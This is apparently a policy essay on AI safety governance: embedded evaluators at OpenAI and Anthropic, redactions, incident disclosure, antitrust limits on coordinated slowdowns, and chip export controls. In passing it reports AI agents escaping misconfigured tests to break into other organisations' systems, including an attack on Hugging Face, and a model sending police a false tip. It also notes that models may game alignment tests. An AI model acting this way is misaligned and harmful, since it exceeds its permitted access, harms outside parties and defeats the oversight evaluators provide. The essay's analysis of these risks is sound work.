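| What the public sees | Conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence | Two reports that explain the limits on the work | A report that includes which requests for access OpenAI refused |

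METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

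Altman promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees it falls short of the promise.

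Two of the restrictions could do real damage. One is the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of its foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them, but legislators and other laboratories will not.

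The other restriction is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumors and honest mistakes. But to get a confirmation, Apollo has to ask about the claim, and managers may guess who made it. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management, and this rule could make them hesitate.

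Even a thorough assessment may be inconclusive. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on Apollo's access may leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users. Apollo would be free to say so, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the limits as an essential part of the deal. That right at least keeps people who read the report from mistaking a weak assessment for a strong one.

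### What redactions leave behind

A company can have broad redaction rights without using them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic removed nothing. The heavy redactions came in November, in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

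The first review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its own risk report, while the second drew on extensive private data. An evaluator who sees more will also see more that the company wants to keep secret, so counting redactions is a poor way to measure openness. The subject of a review also affects how much needs to be kept secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers misaligned agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redactions were important to its conclusions except those noted in the text. Evidence that an agent misbehaved is embarrassing, but it probably helps a competitor less than evidence of how a company speeds up its research.

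The November redactions had a plausible containment purpose, because faster rivals would make pacing harder. They also protected Anthropic's lead. Both motives favored the same redactions, so the choice doesn't show which was stronger.

METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing this.

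But readers have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such trust is premature. The science of loss-of-control risk is so young that it has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make precise claims that an auditor could verify, and a model may score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. Cotra thinks researchers need to see the evidence to develop standards.

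This is a strong argument against copying financial auditing, where the public can rely on an auditor's short opinion because accountants have already agreed on how to measure profit. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Other scientists might have helped interpret the data if they had seen it. One compromise would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator with no stake in the first one's conclusion.

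### Who chooses the evaluator

Suleyman named four obstacles to embedded evaluation in September. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI had settled the start date, at least for themselves, and had begun to define what evaluators would do. The other two obstacles, finding a neutral third party and working out the details with regulators, remain.

Each company still picks its own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, though it may screen them only for matters such as security and conflicts of interest. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering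 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason not to upset its client. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for its pilot, but no other payment.

The ties are social as well as financial. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline the job, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

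METR's public disagreement over the warning threshold is evidence that it doesn't simply do what Anthropic wants, but it doesn't address the point about authority. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, however, and AI evaluators would need similar legal protection before anyone could rely on them to stay after a very damaging report.

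Until then, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every three months, and a narrow right to redact. Serious concerns that management doesn't resolve would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency. Only that last step would give officials at the national layer information they could act on without the company's permission.

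### The false police tip

The four audiences do not include the people an incident directly affects, such as the Philadelphia police in the case of Claude's false tip. Fortune reported that the tip had ended up as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

None of the good reasons for secrecy applied to the police. The tip contained no trade secret, and telling detectives to ignore it would not have helped a criminal. If they had taken the tip seriously, they could have wasted weeks on it or questioned an innocent person.

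Openness can solve only one of the two problems behind the delay. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and Charnock and colleagues note that some of Anthropic's earlier incidents also went undetected at first. The habit of sharing failures that Suleyman wants in the cultural layer therefore depends on better monitoring, which belongs to the technical layer.

Once a company notices an incident, it can warn the people affected within hours and publish later, after it has looked for similar cases. A report on many incidents is more useful to researchers than a series of hurried announcements because it can show a pattern, as Anthropic's did.

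State reporting laws probably didn't require Anthropic to disclose the tip, since nobody was hurt. If the company had said nothing, the police might never have learned that an AI had sent it. Disclosure brought Anthropic bad publicity that a less candid company would have avoided. The police had good reason to complain about the delay, but other companies may conclude that it is safer not to disclose.

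### A weakness in the internet's cryptography

In other cases, publishing everything would be reckless. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, reported that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies made their discoveries separately. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, were not affected.

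This secrecy has a clear protective purpose, because a published method could help criminals or foreign intelligence services attack systems before their owners had time to replace them. The public mainly needed to know that the switch to the newer standards had become more urgent. Both companies said they would complete their own switch in the first half of 2027.

According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This outside confirmation matters because both companies benefit from looking powerful. Like an embedded evaluator, the agency offers a judgment based on more than the public can see.

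The vagueness still causes problems. A bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and people had to rely on the Financial Times to learn that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Naming the safe algorithms might have prevented some of the confusion, but it would also have helped attackers rule out targets.

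The secret will also lose its value as other models improve. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes a serious flaw in ordinary software from 90 days to 30, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Anthropic explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that AI can also help repair it. Google's security team Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026).

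A 30-day deadline would be far too short for cryptography that much of the internet depends on, and Anthropic's policy makes exceptions for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. But two companies have already found weaknesses independently, so a third could do the same, perhaps in a country that would not announce it. The case for withholding the methods is strongest while important systems are still switching to replacements. After that, attackers might still use the methods to read old messages they had recorded, but researchers' claim to see the proof would grow.

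Whether it is wise to tell the US government first also depends on what the government does with the information. Intelligence agencies protect their own country's networks and break into those of others, so they may want to keep some weaknesses secret. For now, the National Security Agency seems to be putting defence first. Three days before the announcement, it urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch.

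### Sharing failures when lawyers are watching

Suleyman wants engineers to share their failures so that others don't repeat them, and the events of summer 2026 support his case. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet from misconfigured tests and broken into other organizations' systems. In August, news reports described a similar failure at Meta. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Developers could do this much more easily if the first company to notice such a problem promptly gave the others a detailed warning.

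A crash in December 1974 showed airlines why they needed to share safety warnings. A TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

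The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons.

Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using the reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it from another source. Among other conditions, the violation must have been inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years. A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it.

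Anonymous reporting in aviation would be hard to copy for a handful of AI companies. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides who filed a report. A report about 700 agents that attacked a software platform would point to OpenAI even without a name. Protection from a regulator would not be enough either, because companies also fear lawsuits from victims, investors and campaigners.

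AI developers also have more to gain from rivals' reports than airlines do. A pilot's report of a confusing runway sign gives other airlines no commercial advantage, but an account of how AI agents coordinated an attack might help a competitor build better agents. Competition law also limits what rivals may share. Forgiving one pilot has little effect on overall aviation safety, but forgiving one frontier developer might remove much of the pressure on a company that accounts for a large share of the total risk.

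Individual engineers are a closer match for pilots, because an engineer who configures a test wrongly may fear for their job as a pilot fears for their license. Several laboratories together employ thousands of these engineers. A neutral body could collect their reports, keep them confidential and publish only lessons drawn from several companies. It would need enough reports to hide each source, so it would work better for common mistakes than for rare disasters.

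Embedded evaluators would be better placed to find out what happened in a serious incident, but their reports could become evidence against the companies that invited them in. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this legal risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues fear that the risk could discourage companies from taking part or from giving deep access. If it did, liability law would undermine a safeguard, even though the threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to prevent harm.

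Aviation has a second system that fits this problem better. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes whether or not the airline agrees, and it names the companies involved. Federal law keeps the Board's own reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would protect an evaluator's analysis without protecting the company from the consequences of its actions. Charnock and colleagues think developers will have to accept much of the remaining risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to uncover problems. Compulsory assessments would at least stop a company from avoiding that risk by keeping evaluators out.

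## Safety agreements between rival companies and competition law

Some safety measures work only if rivals adopt them together. If one company delays a model alone, it loses customers, and a rival soon releases an equally powerful model to the public anyway. Both companies might accept the delay if each could count on the other to do the same. But competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from making such agreements, because agreements to compete less usually harm customers. This conflict directly tests premise 4, that pursuing one layer does not destroy what another needs.

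### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to slow down doesn't violate it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. These include price fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to develop, make or sell less than they otherwise would. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated pause looks very much like an output restriction, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

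The per se rule has some flexibility. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily treat limits on output as illegal per se. Although the NCAA lost that case, the Court applied the rule of reason because college football can't exist unless the teams agree on some things. AI companies would struggle to use the same argument, since they have sold models for years without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

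Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that their industry was an exception. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company would have to risk years of litigation to test this.

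Companies that want more certainty can ask for a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from liability if it meets certain conditions.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways AI companies could cooperate on safety. The legal risk depends on the details, but the main forms can be roughly ranked by it.

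| Form of cooperation | What the companies would do | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Warn each other about attacks, dangerous flaws and attempts to copy their models | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Joint testing | Test each other's models or develop tests together | Low for released models, less certain for unreleased ones |
| Common standards | Agree on how to test models and what counts as safe | Moderate, because a standard can shut out smaller rivals |
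| Agreed release delays | Hold back finished models, for example to give the government longer to examine them | High, because customers have to wait |
| Agreed slowdown | Limit how fast their models improve | Highest |

In the first three agreements, any loss of competition is a side effect. Two companies that exchange warnings about hackers can still compete to build the better model. In a slowdown, the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, and the speed of improvement is one of the main things they compete on. A slowdown may also affect every model a company is developing, while a release delay can apply to one model and end on a fixed date.

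The features that make an agreement to slow AI development effective also make it easier to prosecute. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies its rivals. The rivals then pause work on similar models, and all the companies resume once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but the companies have little assurance that others will pause too. A contract with inspections and penalties would give them that assurance, but it would also put an agreement to restrict output in writing.

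Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. METR, which has evaluators at Anthropic and will also work at OpenAI, is an obvious candidate. Felstead considers this version easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement between the companies.

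### The missing guidelines

Until recently, American companies had some official guidance on such risks. In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

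In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. They were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reported in August that they had issued no guidance on AI security risks, although groups as different as RAND and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute had asked for it. Antitrust experts were still recommending such guidance in November.

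The old guidelines didn't mention AI and would have given little protection to an agreement to slow down. Losing them matters more for joint testing and shared warnings, because a cautious company lawyer might have relied on them there. Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, and two agencies have the power to provide it, but two years later companies still don't have it. This delay also counts against premise 5, that someone keeps the layers coordinated.

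### The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four AI companies endorsed slower development, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss).

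Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several laboratories, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

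The plaintiffs don't argue that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

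Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that the plaintiffs allege an unusual harm, a "quality-adjusted overcharge," in which customers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. As an invented example, if a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth only $18, each customer would lose $2 a month, and damages would be $6 after trebling. For ten million subscribers over a year, damages would come to $720 million. A company might avoid a useful agreement even if it thought such a suit had only a small chance of success.

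The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement hasn't yet affected any product, since development takes months, but they argue that it has already changed what the companies choose to invest in and release. That will be hard to prove. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but it cited its own test results.

The companies also may not have agreed to anything. Musk's three-word endorsement doesn't commit SpaceXAI to any action, and Altman committed to admitting embedded evaluators, not to improving models more slowly. But an illegal agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and the weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed may matter more than the posts. A court would need to know what the companies discussed.

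As of 3 October, none of the four companies had responded to the complaint, and the court had not ruled on the claim. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Stan reports that the plaintiffs cite this exchange as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead. Other executives may conclude that it is safer not to raise the legal question in public, which would make it harder for officials to see what protection companies need.

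### The argument over an exemption

By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", business jargon for building protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson, although he had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Senator Hawley, who wants a vote on his own AI bill, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

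Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". But they propose a way to structure safety talks between companies until Washington provides better leadership.

History gives good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between rivals. In 1969, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research program on air pollution to delay the introduction of smog-control devices. The companies settled without admitting guilt. If the accusation was right, competition would have made cars cleaner sooner, and antitrust law was protecting the public from an agreement that was supposed to benefit it. AI companies could likewise agree on a weak safety standard so that none of them has to pay for a better one.

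Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He argues for a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The Just Security article goes further and supports a bill in Congress that would protect some agreed delays. The article is not a neutral source, since it was written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

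Others think competition law already allows companies enough cooperation on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes protect joint safety work better than the debate about a waiver suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts answered a question about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One thought a standard-setting organization could address the safety concerns under current law, while another preferred direct regulation of AI, saying developers had shown they would not make it safe by themselves.

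One expert on the panel objected to letting courts weigh safety against competition at all, arguing that if safety can excuse an agreement, companies in other industries will ask for the same treatment for jobs, the environment or whatever else is politically popular. This is a reasonable objection to asking judges to create an exception, but it is less persuasive against a statute limited to AI, because Congress would decide how to balance safety and competition.

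### Is the law an obstacle or an excuse?

The clearest evidence that antitrust law prevents useful cooperation concerns distillation, which here means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers have used deceptive accounts to distill American models. The resulting models may have dangerous abilities without the original safeguards.

Each American company sees only part of a distillation campaign, so comparing suspicious accounts and network addresses would help. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns". He also said that distillation had helped reduce the American lead over foreign models from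 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

That testimony is specific, but it doesn't show how much of the lead the companies could have saved by cooperating. They did cooperate to some extent. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. This could be consistent with Meserole's account if they shared ways to detect the copying but didn't plan a joint response, in which case fear of the law limited their cooperation without stopping it.

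A similar problem arose in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that some companies were reluctant to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust risk. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing, but Congress still thought a statute was necessary and passed one in December 2015. Just Security acknowledges that the statute may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law clearer. Legal uncertainty can therefore be an obstacle even when the cooperation is lawful.

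But companies have also failed to take safety measures that antitrust law plainly allows. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it could have kept that promise without an antitrust exemption. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, although its rivals are. Just Security names commercial pressure and personal rivalries as other reasons for the lack of cooperation.

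Some cooperation has gone ahead without an exemption. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. Or each company may simply not have wanted a competitor to study its next product. The test shows that the law allowed at least some joint safety work, but not why the companies left out unreleased models.

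A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say how they would apply antitrust law to a particular project. The process often takes months, so it can't help with an attack already under way. It could help with a permanent arrangement for sharing warnings, which companies have had years to design. A detailed review request would be better evidence of good faith than a request for a broad exemption, because the companies would have to disclose their plans.

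The law is therefore a real barrier to an agreed slowdown and probably to some coordinated delays. For sharing warnings and joint testing, it seems to be one obstacle among several, and companies sometimes have commercial reasons to exaggerate it. Whether the law undermines containment by raising risk depends on what the companies would do without it. It may do so if they would otherwise agree on a slowdown and keep to it, but it reduces risk if they would otherwise agree on low standards, as the carmakers allegedly did.

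### Four ways to remove the conflict

Guidance would be the quickest solution, because the agencies can issue it without Congress. The agencies could explain what companies may share and confirm that they will judge joint safety research under the rule of reason. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Semafor in April that he was open to "creative solutions". But guidance only describes how federal officials intend to enforce the law, so it doesn't bind state attorneys general and would not have prevented *Buist*, a private suit.

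An exemption could also stop private suits. Congress has already given joint research some protection through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason and damages can be limited to the actual loss, but agreements to restrict output are excluded. Felstead suggests extending the act to cover pauses in response to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review.

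The bill that Just Security supports is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which the Democratic senator Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 with two members of the House. It covers six kinds of risk, including:

- theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off
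- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers

Companies could share information about these risks, help each other and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. They would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce a listed risk. The department could ask a court to stop even a well-meant agreement if it was likely to make things worse.

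Requiring that safety be an agreement's exclusive purpose prevents a lot of abuse, but it might also exclude the slowdown Amodei wants. The plaintiffs in *Buist* quote him as arguing that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that joins a pact partly to protect its market share has two purposes, even if it is sincere about safety. Requiring only that safety be the main purpose would better fit companies' actual motives, but it would be easier to exploit. Either version would permit an agreement without requiring one, so a company could still refuse to join, or could leave when it fell behind.

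If the government ran the coordination, officials would set the terms and companies would deal mainly with them. Just Security describes companies that might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model but fear falling behind if they do so alone. If officials asked each company separately for 90 days, the companies would not have to negotiate with each other. Each company would still want to know that its rivals had accepted, so the government would have to publish the answers or make the request compulsory.

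The government could also sponsor the agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. But the act is meant for national defence, and an administration that wants American companies to outpace China may not want to use it to slow them down. A future administration might, but the coordination could then last only until the next election.

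A statute requiring every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a certain threshold would resolve the conflict most completely, because no company would need its rivals' agreement. Felstead points out that obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy. The statute would also apply to companies that refused to join a voluntary pact, and officials could punish violations instead of relying on competitors to retaliate. But Congress would have to agree on the threshold, and a mistake in the tests behind it would affect every developer at once. A US statute would also do little about developers in other countries.

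These solutions suit different kinds of cooperation. Guidance is probably enough for joint tests and most warnings about threats, because the main problem there is legal uncertainty. Release delays need an exemption or government supervision, since guidance would leave companies exposed to private suits. A binding rule would be the hardest to pass, but it is the best choice for a general slowdown because an exemption would let the companies that profit from the AI race set its pace.

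## Chip export controls and cooperation with China

If American developers slowed down together, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The US government could make that harder by limiting China's access to advanced chips, or it could persuade China to slow down too. Amodei wants it to try both. Chip controls belong to the national layer and an agreement with China to the international one, so trying both is another test of premise 4, that pursuing one layer does not destroy what another needs. The controls might give American developers time to work on safety, but they might also make China less willing to agree to anything.

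### What the controls restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the main controls in October 2022. Companies need a license to export chips above a performance threshold to China, or to export many of the machines that make such chips. The controls extend to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC can't avoid them by shipping from Taiwan. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some older types.

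The rules have since changed several times, mostly toward more control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts".

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS rewrites the performance test, after Nvidia designs chips for China that stay just under the old limit | Tighter |
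| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

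Before January 2026, BIS had in effect presumed it would refuse licenses for the H200. Under the new policy, a seller had to show that the sale wouldn't leave American customers short of chips, that the Chinese buyer had screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the US. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that from December 2025 through May 2026 BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had applied to sell. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US government lists as Chinese military companies.

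Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. The records, dated May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July, a senior official told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. By then Beijing was also restricting the trade. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips each company could buy under its American license had to stay outside mainland China.

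Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company had stopped shipping them by mid-November. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May.

Chinese companies can use chips they don't own by renting computing power from data centers abroad. The November rule targets this practice. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits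 in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. Frontier developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites, and data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass chips on (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies, is among those under suspicion.

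### What a longer lead could buy

Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down alone only as far as the size of their lead allows. If American models are six months ahead, American developers can spend six extra months on safety before a Chinese rival has an equally capable model. If they slow down for longer, the most capable models will come from developers that American auditors and courts have no power over.

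Chips affect the lead because developers need them to train models, test ideas and serve customers. Controls that extended a six-month lead to a year would double the time available for safety work. They would also reinforce any pacing agreement between American companies, since a company is more likely to accept a delay if it doesn't expect a foreign rival to overtake it.

The lead may not be that long. Meserole estimated it at 4–6 months, after a large drop that the controls hadn't prevented. The drop was partly due to distillation, which reduces a developer's need for chips. The controls may still have helped, because the lead could have shrunk further without them, but nobody can observe how far ahead American companies would be if China had been free to buy chips since 2022.

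American developers would also have to use the lead to slow down and do safety work. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give them time for this work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". That could be true if China slowed down as well. If only American companies slow down, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, and a government determined to keep all of it can't let them slow down at all.

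Controls might also help by giving the US something to offer in negotiations, since it can promise to relax them. The chips could help verify an agreement if they had a mechanism for confirming their location.

A location check could work by timing a chip's reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometers away. Inspectors could use such checks to confirm that a declared data center still has its declared chips.

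These checks can't reveal what a chip is computing, so inspectors would need another way to tell whether a data center was training a forbidden model or running a search engine. The checks also wouldn't cover Chinese chips unless China built the same function into them. China is already suspicious of the idea. In July 2025, after US lawmakers proposed compulsory location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and remote shutdown functions in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that the chip had such functions.

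These benefits also conflict. The US can extend its lead by keeping American chips out of China, but it can use American chips to monitor Chinese training only if China has them.

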